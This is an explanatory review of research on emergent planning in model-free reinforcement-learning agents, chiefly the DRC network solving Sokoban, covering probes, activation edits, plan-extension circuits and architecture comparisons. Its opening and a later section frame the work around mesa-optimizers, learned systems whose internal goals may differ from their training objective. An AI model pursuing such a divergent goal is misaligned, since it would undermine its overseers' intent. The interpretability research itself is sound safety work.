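# Conditions under which planning emerges in model-free reinforcement-learning agents

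## What does it mean for a model-free agent to plan, and how can planning be detected?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs, called agents, through reward. At each time step, an agent observes its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. Some agents choose their actions by planning, which means predicting where possible courses of action would lead and acting on the result. Engineers normally build this ability in by giving the agent a model of its environment and a search program that uses the model. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) described agents that had neither part but behaved much like planners, and later researchers have found plans inside agents of the same kind. Why reward alone should produce planning, and under what conditions, is still an open question. Any answer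 depends on what counts as planning and how to recognise it in a network that nobody designed to plan.

The question matters for safety because an agent designed without a planner may still learn to plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) connects the question to "mesa-optimizers", AI systems that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning and whose goals may differ from the training objective.

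### Agents with a model and agents without one

An agent's policy is a function that maps its observations so far to a probability for each available action. The agent is trained to achieve a high return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards: Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and later rewards count for less when it is below 1. A value function estimates the expected return from the current situation under that policy.

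In actor-critic training, one network produces both the policy (the actor) and the value estimate (the critic). After each action, the algorithm compares the return g that followed with the critic's estimate v, and moves the policy's parameters in the direction (g − v)∇log π(a), where π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the chosen action. This makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turned out worse. No term in this update depends on predicting the next observation. The method is called model-free because it trains a policy from reward without giving the agent, or separately training, an explicit model of how the environment changes.

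By contrast, MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go, shogi and Atari video games, plans with a learned model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three learned functions. The first encodes past observations into a hidden state. The second, the dynamics function, takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third, the prediction function, gives a policy and a value for any hidden state. Before each move, a handwritten algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search applies the dynamics function repeatedly to build a tree of imagined continuations, using 800 simulations per search in the board games and 50 in Atari. The agent then picks a move with probability proportional to how often the search visited it.

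MuZero's code contains an explicit model and planner. A model-free agent's code contains neither. However, the term "model-free" describes how the agent was built and trained, and doesn't specify what its weights learned to compute.

### Two standards for planning

Planning is usually defined as requiring a model of the environment. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, follows Sutton and Barto's standard textbook in treating planning as producing or improving decisions "by computing with a model of the environment". Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023), in *Thinker*, similarly define it as interacting with a world model to inform the choice of actions. Under either definition, a model-free agent can plan only if a model that formed inside its network during training counts.

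Guez and colleagues prefer to treat planning as a property of the agent's interactions rather than tie its definition to a mechanism. They question whether a definition should deny that a deep network is effectively planning if it has learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They look for three signs of planning. The agent should generalise across a combinatorial environment, where the pieces can be arranged in far more ways than training could cover, because a planner can work out each new arrangement on the spot, while a simple approximator would struggle to predict it. It should learn from little data, much as the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every chess position. It should also do better when it has more time to compute before acting, especially where mistakes are permanent.

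Some agents could pass on all three counts without planning. A learned heuristic maps situations directly to actions without evaluating future consequences when the agent chooses, and a good enough heuristic can generalise widely. Extra time can also help an agent that does not plan. A network may need several passes just to carry information from one side of a board to the other, so a pattern-matcher can improve after a pause because it then has information about the whole board. An agent could also learn to imitate a planner's choices. MuZero's training pushes its policy network to match the output of the tree search, and Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the program still played Atari well when it chose moves by the policy network alone. They suggest that the network had internalised the benefits of search, but scores cannot show whether it had learned to perform a search itself.

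MuZero also shows that the behavioural standard can miss a real planner. The full program clearly plans, yet its Atari results improved only slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100. A planner gains little from extra thinking time if its model is inaccurate or if its search normally finishes in the time available. Data efficiency describes how an agent learned, and an agent that learned slowly may still plan once it has learned.

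*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) defines planning by what happens inside the agent. The agent must form possible future action sequences, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by these plans when it acts. This is decision-time planning, which is what "planning" means from here on. The paper sets aside "background planning", in which an agent uses a model during training to improve its policy. Its definition differs from the textbook one only in not requiring an explicit world model. The agent must still predict consequences, but it can do so by any means.

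The perfect imitator fails this standard if it goes straight from position to move. That is the right verdict if the question is about mechanism, but it is less useful for predicting how much foresight the agent's behaviour will show. Value iteration is harder to classify. Schrittwieser and colleagues list it beside tree search as a planning algorithm. It spreads estimates of future reward outward from the goal until every location has one, and the agent then steps towards the neighbouring location with the highest estimate. Predicted consequences determine the action, but the algorithm never produces a sequence of actions, so a network that had learned something like it would seem to fail the requirement that an agent form plans.

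However, the evaluation requirement is loose enough to admit doubtful cases. Taufeeque and colleagues separate several notions that the word "planning" tends to conflate. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model can read the plan from the network's current state and if editing that state changes the plan as the simple model would predict. Search is a stronger notion, in which the system generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes, and selects the one with the highest value. A network could hold a plan that drives its behaviour and improve it by local rules, such as extending a path across open floor and erasing it at a wall, without comparing alternatives. To an outside observer, these revisions would look like evaluation. The term "internal search" is best reserved for planning that a network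 does in its activations by generating, comparing and revising candidate plans.

### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

These ideas have mainly been tested in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse. The usual research version has four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid with walls along the edge, leaving an 8×8 area for play. The agent moves up, down, left or right. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is behind it, in which case nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. A level ends when every box is on a target or after about 120 steps. Guez and colleagues give a reward of 10 for finishing, 1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one, and −0.01 for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues report a step penalty of 0.1 for the agent they trained.

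Because the agent can only push, some moves cannot be undone. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and if the corner is not a target, the level can't be solved. Other traps depend on the order of moves. Bush and colleagues designed levels in which one box is next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, while another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, making the level unsolvable. The agent has to push that box out of the way first. In 1997 Joseph Culberson proved that Sokoban, on boards of any size, is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for every board.

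DeepMind released its levels as a public dataset, Boxoban, in three sets that differ in difficulty. The unfiltered set comes from a random level generator and has 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a small network with a single memory layer, wiping its memory at every time step, until it solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept those the network failed to solve in ten attempts, which gave 450,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. For the hard set, they trained a larger network with three memory layers on a mix of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. They then took a separate batch of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that this network failed to solve in ten attempts.

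A Boxoban level therefore counts as difficult because a particular network failed to solve it. Many such levels presumably have long solutions or demand much foresight, but they need not. The network that filtered the medium set could not carry any computation over from one move to the next, so the set probably over-represents levels where doing so helps. Experimenters often use this set to measure what an agent gains from more time.

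### The DRC agent

The research centres on the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an agent that Guez and colleagues built from standard parts and trained with an actor-critic algorithm.

At time step t, the agent receives an observation xₜ, an image of the board. An encoder made of convolutional layers turns the image into a block of numbers iₜ. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so the block keeps the layout of the board. In Sokoban, each square gets its own column of 32 numbers.

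The block then enters a stack of D memory layers. Each is a ConvLSTM, a convolutional version of the long short-term memory network (LSTM), and holds two blocks, a cell state c and an output h. To update them, the layer applies 3×3 filters to the encoded observation, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. This produces three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and a candidate for new content. The new cell state is the old one multiplied by the forget gate, plus the candidate multiplied by the input gate. The new output is the output gate multiplied by tanh(c). The layer does this for each square, so the memory has the same spatial layout as the board.

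One pass through the whole stack is a tick. An ordinary recurrent network makes one pass per time step; a DRC makes N, always with the same weights. If f stands for one tick and sₜ₋₁ for all the cell states and outputs left over from the previous time step, then

sₜ = f(f(…f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ)…, iₜ), iₜ), with f applied N times.

Every layer receives the encoded observation at every tick. The bottom layer also receives the top layer's output from the previous tick. In addition, each layer receives the average and maximum of its own previous output over the whole board, which lets information cross the board faster than it could through 3×3 filters alone. After the last tick, the network combines the top layer's output with iₜ, flattens the result, and passes it through a small fully connected network that produces the action probabilities and the value estimate.

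A DRC(D,N) has D layers and runs for N ticks per time step. DRC(3,3), the version researchers study most, applies memory layers nine times in sequence between an observation and the action, so its serial depth is nine, excluding the encoder and final layers. Adding layers increases both the number of weights and the amount of computation, while adding ticks increases only computation. The state also persists between time steps, so the network can continue a computation from one move to the next.

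The DRC has no component that represents a tree, simulates an action or holds a transition function, and Guez and colleagues stress that it has no special structure for planning. Chung and colleagues, however, classify it as a special architecture meant to make general planning easier. The disagreement is partly about wording. The DRC's components are common, but a memory shaped like the board and several passes per move suit a grid puzzle very well, and other architectures differ in whether they learn to plan.

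Bush's group and Taufeeque's group each trained their own DRC(3,3), with slightly different inputs from DeepMind's. DeepMind's agent received small pictures of the tiles, Taufeeque's received one coloured pixel per tile, and Bush's received a symbolic code for the contents of each square.

### Three tests for a hidden planner

The simplest test, which needs no access to the network's internals, is to hold the agent still for the first few steps of an episode. During these thinking steps the board does not change, but the agent's memory keeps updating, so five of them give a DRC(3,3) 15 extra ticks before its first move. The weights stay fixed and no new information arrives, so any rise in the share of levels solved has to come from the additional computation. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a plain-language summary of the work by Bush's group, argues that an agent that plans step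 by step has reason to improve during a pause, whereas one that looks up a remembered response has no particular reason to. A gain is therefore evidence against a policy whose answer is complete after one time step, but it could come from either search or slow perception. The absence of a gain is even less conclusive, since the search may already have finished, or the pause may have driven the memory into states that never occurred in training.

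A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to read a chosen concept from a network's activations. It gives each possible answer k a score w_k · g, where g is the vector of activations and w_k is a learned vector of weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues chose two concepts that apply to single squares. One is whether the agent will step onto the square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction. The other is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. The possible answers for each are the four directions and "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the experimenters can label the squares only after the episode ends.

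Their main probe has just 160 weights and reads only the 32 numbers at a single square, so it cannot trace a route across the board by itself. If it correctly predicts that a box will leave this square to the left in twenty moves, the network must already have brought the relevant information there. Bush and colleagues score probes by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each answer and averages over the answers with equal weight. Plain accuracy would be misleading because most squares are labelled "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would score well.

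They also train a baseline probe of the same kind on the raw observation, to see how much a linear classifier can extract from it alone. This control is useful but weak, because a network might compute some non-linear feature of the board for a purely reactive purpose, and that feature might happen to correlate with later moves. It helps if the probe can predict far ahead, so a checklist of evidence in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes representations that predict several future steps, not only the next action.

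Probing can also provide evidence against a hypothesis about how an agent plans. For example, an agent might store its plan as a timed list, with one entry for its action in two steps, another for its action in three, and so on. Bush and colleagues trained probes for these entries. Poor scores would be evidence that the agent does not plan in that format, or at least does not store the plan linearly. However, probing would miss a plan made in terms that no researcher has thought to probe for.

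Running a probe at every tick of a forced pause shows whether the decoded plan increasingly matches what the agent later does. An increasing match would be more direct evidence than the solve rate that the agent builds its plan step by step. However, the probe's labels record the agent's own behaviour rather than the correct solution, so a network that settled firmly on a bad plan would also score well.

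A probe cannot establish that the network uses the information it decodes. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) analyses the movement paths of foraging agents and decodes information from their recurrent states, and its cautious term, "planning-like behavior", suits evidence of this strength. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change an internal representation and check whether behaviour changes as predicted, which is called a causal intervention. Bush and colleagues add a probe's vector to the activations at a chosen square, g′ = g + w_k. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They add the vector for "never" at the squares along the short route, and at the start of the long route they add the vector for the direction that leads into it. The intervention succeeds only if the agent then solves the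 level by the long route. As a control, they add random vectors of similar size to rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect.

Using such an edit to change the agent's very next move shows little, because every policy must represent its next move somewhere. The "never" vectors are also open to doubt, because the experimenters renew them at every step. They might therefore work like a barrier across the short route, which even an agent without a plan would avoid. Bush and colleagues therefore also ran a version without them, leaving only the push towards the long route. Taufeeque and colleagues instead make the smallest change that lifts the probe's score above a set threshold. They note that a threshold set too low has no effect, while one set too high makes the agent begin to act at random. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and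 colleagues (2025) delete information instead of steering the agent. They set the previous values of selected parts of the memory to zero and recompute those parts from the previous observation only, which removes long-term information but keeps the results of short-term computation. If the agent then fails levels that it used to solve, it was relying on stored information and not working everything out afresh at each move.

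Evaluation is the hardest requirement to test. Bush and colleagues look for cases where the decoded plan changes from a tempting route that turns out to be impossible to a longer one that works. However, a rule that erased any path running into an obstacle could produce the same change. To distinguish evaluation from such a rule, one would want to find competing plans in the network at the same moment and some quantity that ranks them. This is why Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for a stored value attached to each plan.

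## What have researchers found inside agents that appear to plan?

Two research groups have looked inside trained DRC(3,3) agents, and both found that the agent's memory holds something like a map of the board, marked with the pushes and steps the agent is going to make. The network builds this map over several ticks, and when researchers alter it, the agent's behaviour often changes to match. Researchers have found it harder to establish whether the network compares alternative routes while building the map, as internal search requires, or marks a single route and revises it.

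### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million time steps on the unfiltered Boxoban levels. They trained probes on 3,000 episodes to predict the directions of future steps and box pushes, and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Each of the agent's three memory layers had its own probes, which took the layer's cell state after the last tick of each time step as input.

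These probes scored far higher than the baseline probes, which read the raw observation. The experimenters also tried probes that read a 3×3 patch of squares instead of one. The larger patch greatly helped the baseline, presumably because a box's surroundings, such as a wall beside it, limit where it can go. It barely helped the probes that read the cell state, apparently because the network had already gathered what it needed from the surrounding squares and stored the result at the square itself. Scores were similar in all three layers, so the plan is present in each of them.

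When Bush and colleagues decoded every square of a board and drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows tended to form routes from particular boxes to particular targets. These routes often made up a complete solution very early in the episode. Some maps contained errors, far more of them in the agent's own steps, especially its walks between pushes, than in the box routes. The researchers infer that the network mainly works out where the boxes should go and then adds the walking.

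The maps also improve with extra computation. In 1,000 episodes that began with five thinking steps, macro F1 rose over the 15 extra ticks for both concepts. The experimenters saved a copy of the agent after every million time steps for the first 50 million. Copies whose final memory layer gave better probe scores gained more from five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because many things improve together early in training, but it would be surprising if the decoded plans were unrelated to the benefit of thinking.

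In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar analysis on a DRC(3,3) they had trained separately and for longer, about 2 billion time steps. They used the hard levels and left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming. Their probes used more of the memory, taking the cell states and outputs of all three layers at a square. The F1 score was 86.4% for the box-direction probe and 72.3% for the agent-direction probe. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution to an unfiltered training level takes 30 steps.

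The box routes in this network also grew longer and more accurate during thinking steps. The agent sometimes walks in a loop early in a level, which gives it extra ticks before it touches a box. Its plan changes faster during these loops.

### Watching a plan change

To see how plans form, Bush and colleagues designed small levels and decoded the box routes at successive ticks or time steps. In one level, the plan decoded after the first tick moves a box at the upper left along the obvious short route, down through a corridor to the central target. This route cannot work because the box would block the corridor, and the agent could not reach the box's left side to push it right towards the target. The agent would also lose access to another box and target at the lower left. Over the following ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces the short one. The revision is complete within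 the first two time steps, or six ticks.

In another level, the early plan sends two boxes to the same target, which is the only one that the first box can reach. If the second box got there first, the level would become unsolvable. By the fifth tick, the plan sends the second box to a different target.

Many routes grew forward from a box one stretch at a time, and many grew backward from a target, until the two parts met. Several routes could grow in a single tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, in which a planner works from the start and the goal at once. Most planning programs in reinforcement learning search only forward, so training produced a different method from the one an engineer would probably have built in.

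The experimenters also gave the agent boards unlike any in its training. It still formed routes between boxes and targets when there were five or six of each. When a new wall blocked an obvious route after the episode had begun, the agent replaced that route with another. It also formed box routes on boards where the experimenters had removed its character, so nothing could push the boxes. In some of these cases, the plan later disappeared from the agent's memory, and the experimenters don't know why.

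The experimenters chose these examples and built the levels to make plans easy to see. The examples are vivid, but they do not show how often the network revises a plan or how often its revisions are right.

### Changing the plan

If the agent follows the map in its memory, editing the map should redirect it. Bush and colleagues tested this with the edits described earlier, which steer the agent from a short route to a long one. They used two sets of 200 levels, each made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In one set, the routes are ways for the agent to reach the boxes, and in the other they are ways for a box to reach its target. The table gives success rates averaged over five separately trained probes and, for the random vectors, over five sets.

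| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked more often than the random ones in every case. For agent routes in the third layer, however, the random vectors had a mean success rate of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of the five random sets must have diverted the agent in well over half the levels. Apparently, a strong disturbance along the short route can sometimes divert the agent regardless of what the disturbance represents. The cleanest comparison is for box routes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked and the probe's vectors worked four times in five.

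In the experimenters' illustrated examples, the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour. Four steps into the episode, the plan followed the long route. This suggests that the edit changed the agent's plan rather than just pushing the agent off course at each step.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test. They edited the memory during ordinary play on hard levels, where no one had prepared a convenient alternative route, and checked whether the agent's action changed as intended. Edits made with the box probe succeeded in 49.3% of cases. Many failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box, for example against a wall it later needed to leave. The researchers therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious trap. By this measure, the box probe succeeded in 82.5% of cases.

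The agent probe did much worse, at 7.1% on average and 20.7% at best. The rates of 90 to 99% for agent routes in the table are far higher, but they come from a different kind of test. In the levels with two walking routes, the agent walks without pushing a box. In ordinary play, much of its movement is pushing, and the later circuit analysis found that the plan for the agent's own steps affects its action only when it is not pushing. The edits also differed, because Taufeeque's group changed only the current square of the object concerned, leaving contradictory information elsewhere in the memory. When they stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it.

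### How the network draws and erases routes

A probe can detect information in a network, but it doesn't reveal how the network produced it. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the inner workings of the network they had trained for the 2024 study and found that they could read most of the plan without a probe.

Each of the three memory layers produces 32 output channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 and labelled 59 path channels. Twenty of these show future box movements, ten show the agent's own, and 29 combine several directions. For example, in a channel for pushing boxes right, a strong activation at a square means the agent will push a box right when it is on that square. The other 37 include some that mark targets and other objects, some that carry the next action to the output, and 21 that the researchers could not interpret.

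Some path channels cover about ten steps ahead, and others cover up to about 50. This division lets the network represent two pushes across the same square, which a single marking could not do when two boxes may have to cross it at different times and in different directions. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel. While the earlier push is pending, its marking suppresses the later one in the short-term channels. Once the agent has made the first push, the suppression ends and the second push moves into the short-term channels.

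The network draws a route in stages. First, the filters that process the image place a few markings next to boxes, targets and the agent. Filters in the memory layers, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, then lengthen these fragments. For the channel p that marks pushes to the right, an idealised version of one update is

p(x, y) gains a · p(x − 1, y) + b · p(x + 1, y),

where x counts squares from left to right and a and b are positive weights. The first term copies a marking one square to the right, which extends a route forward from a box. The second copies it one square to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. Other kernels carry a marking from one direction's channel to another's, so that a route can turn a corner. These have smaller weights, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them. The real kernels are less tidy than the formula, and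 the result passes through the gates of the memory layer.

The forward kernel for pushing right encodes the Sokoban rule that a box pushed right moves one square to the right, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model. The network's weights contain some of the rules for how boxes move, although nobody trained it to predict the next board and it does not produce an image of one.

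Negative values at walls, targets and other boundaries stop routes from extending past where they should end. They also let the network erase a bad route. The kernels copy negative values as well as positive ones, so a negative value at the far end of a route spreads back along it and cancels the markings that led there.

When a box has two open routes, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the square where the routes split, until the strongest activation remains and the others fade. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one down then right, the other right then down. Both routes were about equally active at first, but within two time steps one had displaced the other. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

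In one 20×20 level, these parts work together. The network extends one route forward from the box and another backward from the target. At a junction, the backward route can go straight on or turn. The kernels for going straight have larger weights, so the straight option suppresses the turn. The route continues to a wall, turns, and runs into a second wall, which puts a strong negative value at the end of the route. That value spreads back towards the junction and weakens the straight option. The turn at the junction then becomes active, and the new route grows until it meets the one from the box, completing the correct solution.

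To test this account, the researchers made the negative values near the second wall positive. The network then kept the bad route and extended it straight through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when a marking had lost more than half its strength just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Changing the neighbour's sign preserved the marking in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers expected a lower figure for short-term channels because negative values there also help the network choose between directions and avoid traps.

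Erasure at walls doesn't fully explain the plugged corridor described earlier, where no wall blocks the box but the agent can't get behind it to push. To reject that route, the network's computation has to depend on where the agent can walk. Taufeeque's group mention rules of thumb for avoiding traps, but they have not traced a circuit that would reject such a route. They also can't explain what determines when the agent leaves one box to work on another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes which plan it follows.

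### Are the probes reading a plan or a predictable future?

Sokoban is deterministic, so if the agent follows a fixed policy, its future depends on the current board and its memory, whether or not it plans. Suppose a policy always pushes the nearest box towards the nearest target. A network that followed this rule would have to compute which target is nearest to which box just to choose its next move. A probe could use the same information to predict many later moves, and so beat the baseline, even if the network had no plan.

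This worry was partly justified. In their circuit analysis, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the earlier probes gave weight not only to the path channels but also to channels that merely correlate with later moves. When they edited the box-movement channels directly, the agent took the intended action 86.3% of the time, slightly more than the 82.5% for the box probe. For the agent's own movements, the direct edit raised the rate from 20.7% to 53.2%.

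Some of the interventions are stronger evidence against the objection than others. The highest success rates in the 2025 study, about 99%, came from editing channels that carry the next action to the output, but any policy needs such channels. Even for edits to path channels, the researchers measured success by the agent's immediate action. The two-route levels provide better evidence because an edit there changes a whole sequence of moves, although the "never" vectors may have worked partly as a barrier.

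Deleting the stored plan tests the objection more directly, because it should do little harm to a reactive policy. When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the long-term contents of the 59 path channels, the solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while wiping the same number of randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The agent therefore depends heavily on information carried over from earlier computation, most of which is in the channels that mark future moves.

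The circuit analysis also explained an earlier failure. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had replaced the output layers, which accept only 10×10 boards, with small probes so that the memory layers could run on larger ones. The altered network solved 64 of 484 levels that were longer than ten squares in both dimensions. On simple zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15×15 and failed on anything bigger, however much thinking time it was given. From the path channels, the researchers later found that it failed because activations fade as a route gets longer. When they multiplied the weights of the kernels that maintain and extend routes by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the level with the two walls. A larger multiplier could make the activations chaotic.

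The network stores future moves, works them out by extending routes, and relies on them when it acts. A reactive policy whose future moves were merely predictable would not explain these results. By the 2024 paper's definitions, the network causally represents a plan. This conclusion is secure for the network that the researchers reverse-engineered, and likely for the one that Bush's group studied, where the interventions and the pattern of plan formation agree with it.

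### Does the network compare its plans?

The evidence for search has changed over time. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They found no sign that it held several plans at once, and a probe for the value of each plan failed. Thinking steps also did not help most on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine the most positions. They noted that the network might be searching by a different method.

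Taufeeque and colleagues' 2025 findings fill part of this gap. In the level with two equal routes, the agent's memory holds both at once, and a known mechanism selects between them. The researchers liken the strength of activation to a value. Targets increase it and obstacles reduce it, and both effects spread along the route.

It is less clear what this strength measures. If it tracked reward, it would be higher for the shorter of two routes, because of the step penalty. The researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's starting memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer. When they left three squares to go on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network seems to choose whichever route connects first and most strongly. In ordinary play, this is usually the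 shorter one, because it takes fewer ticks to draw.

This is internal search in a limited sense. The network generates candidate routes for a box, drops those that run into obstacles, and selects from the rest. Nobody has shown that it generates two complete solutions to a level and compares their rewards. How much that matters depends on how strictly one defines "evaluation". The network does check whether a route is possible, and for a puzzle with a small penalty per step, that may be most of the evaluation worth doing.

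Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment. They argue that it plans internally and that its learned value differs, harmlessly, from the reward used in training. The claim about planning has strong support, but the one about value rests on a looser analogy and a few constructed levels. The researchers list several ways in which activation strength differs from a normal value function.

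### A re-examination by AI agents

In October 2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* described an attempt to have AI systems repeat the analysis by Bush's group. Six agents built on language models worked in Station, a shared research environment where they propose projects, run experiments and read one another's papers. The researchers gave them the Sokoban environment, a trained agent and the question of whether such an agent forms internal plans, but withheld the original paper and internet access.

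The researchers divided the original paper's main results into 11 findings. Station recovered 8.33 of them on average over three runs. It recovered nearly all of the four findings about probing, 64% of the four about how plans form, and 60% of the three about interventions. It missed bidirectional search, although its agents had generally found concepts similar to those Bush's group had used to identify it. Two other AI research systems, given the same materials and at least as much time for experiments, recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings.

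The result may not be fully independent of the original paper. The language models have knowledge cutoffs between January 2025 and January 2026, and the paper came out in April 2025, so at least some of them could have been trained on it. Earlier work on planning in DRC agents was public well before any of the cutoffs. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out prior exposure, but say that direct questioning of the models did not produce most of the findings, and that they counted a finding only if the final report supported it with experimental evidence. The models' failure to find bidirectional search is also some evidence against simple recall, since the original paper states that result in its abstract.

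The scoring rewards agreement with one particular analysis. For example, one of the 11 items requires an intervention on levels specially designed with a short and a long route, so a different but equally sound experiment would get no credit for that item. A language model did the marking, and its majority verdicts matched those of one of the original paper's authors in 64 of 66 judgements. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers. With those reservations, the study suggests that other investigators can easily obtain the probe findings from a trained agent, but that the account of how plans form is harder to reach.

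Station's agents studied a network that had already learned to plan, so their success doesn't show that planning would emerge again in a new one. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by examining four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights, besides the two that the groups studied in detail. In each, an automatic labelling method found 28 to 36 channels that predict the movements of boxes or the agent, including both short-term and long-term channels. All four had plan extension kernels, and most of the networks showed the same suppression between competing directions. Planning is therefore a repeatable result of training in this architecture and this game. There is less evidence for other networks, although Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a ResNet, which has no recurrence, and evidence of plans in DRC agents with other numbers of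 layers and ticks.

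## Which network architectures learn to plan?

Researchers have found signs of internal plans in two kinds of network that learned Sokoban through model-free reinforcement learning: the DRC and a deep residual network (ResNet), which has no memory. The evidence for the ResNet is preliminary. Both networks are convolutional and keep the layout of the board in their activations. For most other architectures trained on the game, the only published evidence is their scores.

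### The 2019 comparison

Guez and colleagues trained seven networks on the unfiltered Boxoban levels and tested them on unseen levels from the same set. Besides DRC(3,3), they trained three general-purpose networks: a CNN, a ResNet and a one-dimensional LSTM. The CNN is a stack of convolutional layers with no memory. The ResNet is a deeper stack, with 27 convolutional layers and shortcuts that make it easier to train by adding each block's input to its output. The LSTM has three layers and three ticks, like DRC(3,3), but its memory is a list of numbers with no spatial layout. The other three networks, I2A, ATreeC and VIN, have some form of planning built into their structure.

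| Network | Parameters | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 2.0 million | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 52.6 million | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | 2.1 million | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 7.8 million | 21% | 84% |
| One-dimensional LSTM | 2.2 million | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 3.3 million | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 0.06 million | 12% | 56% |

Network size does not explain the DRC's lead. The CNN has slightly more parameters than the DRC but left eight times as many levels unsolved. The ResNet has about 26 times as many parameters as the DRC but left four times as many levels unsolved. The DRC's memory layers are also small. DRC(1,1) has two fewer of them than DRC(3,3) and has 1.75 million parameters, so each layer must contribute about 145,000. About four-fifths of DRC(3,3)'s parameters are therefore outside its memory.

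However, the comparison does not isolate what made the DRC better, because the networks also differ in depth, filter size and computation per move. VIN has only 62,506 parameters and may have been too small. On the other hand, the reporting method favored VIN and ATreeC. The experimenters searched over settings for each, including 102 combinations for VIN on Sokoban, and averaged the five best runs. For the other networks, they averaged five runs with fixed settings.

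More importantly, a solve rate does not measure planning. The small network used to filter the medium levels had almost no capacity to build a plan in stages and no way to keep one for the next move, yet it solved 95% of the unfiltered levels, more than the CNN in the table and nearly as many as the ResNet. Most unfiltered levels evidently don't require much step-by-step computation, so a score in the nineties could come from a good learned heuristic. A low score is equally weak evidence that a network does not plan, since ATreeC searches a tree of possible actions by design and solved 57%.

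### Networks with planning built in

VIN, or Value Iteration Network, has the structure of value iteration, the algorithm that spreads estimates of future reward outward from a goal. From an image of the map, convolutional layers produce a reward R for every location. The network then repeatedly updates a map of values V. In one of the two versions that Guez and colleagues tried, each update is

Qₐ = R + γ(Wₐ ∗ V), followed by V = maxₐ Qₐ,

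where a is one of several abstract actions, Wₐ is a small learned filter for that action, ∗ means convolution, and γ is a discount factor. Each round lets a location take account of rewards slightly further away. At the end, the network reads the values near the player and chooses a move.

VIN's built-in structure suits navigation very well and gave it a large early lead in Gridworld, a game in which the agent walks to a goal on a 32×32 map full of obstacles. After one million steps, VIN solved 80% of the maps, compared with 30% for DRC(3,3) and 3% for a CNN. VIN had about 20,000 parameters, while the DRC had 4.4 million. By ten million steps, the DRC had slightly overtaken VIN without that built-in structure, solving 99% of the maps to VIN's 97%, and the CNN had reached 90%.

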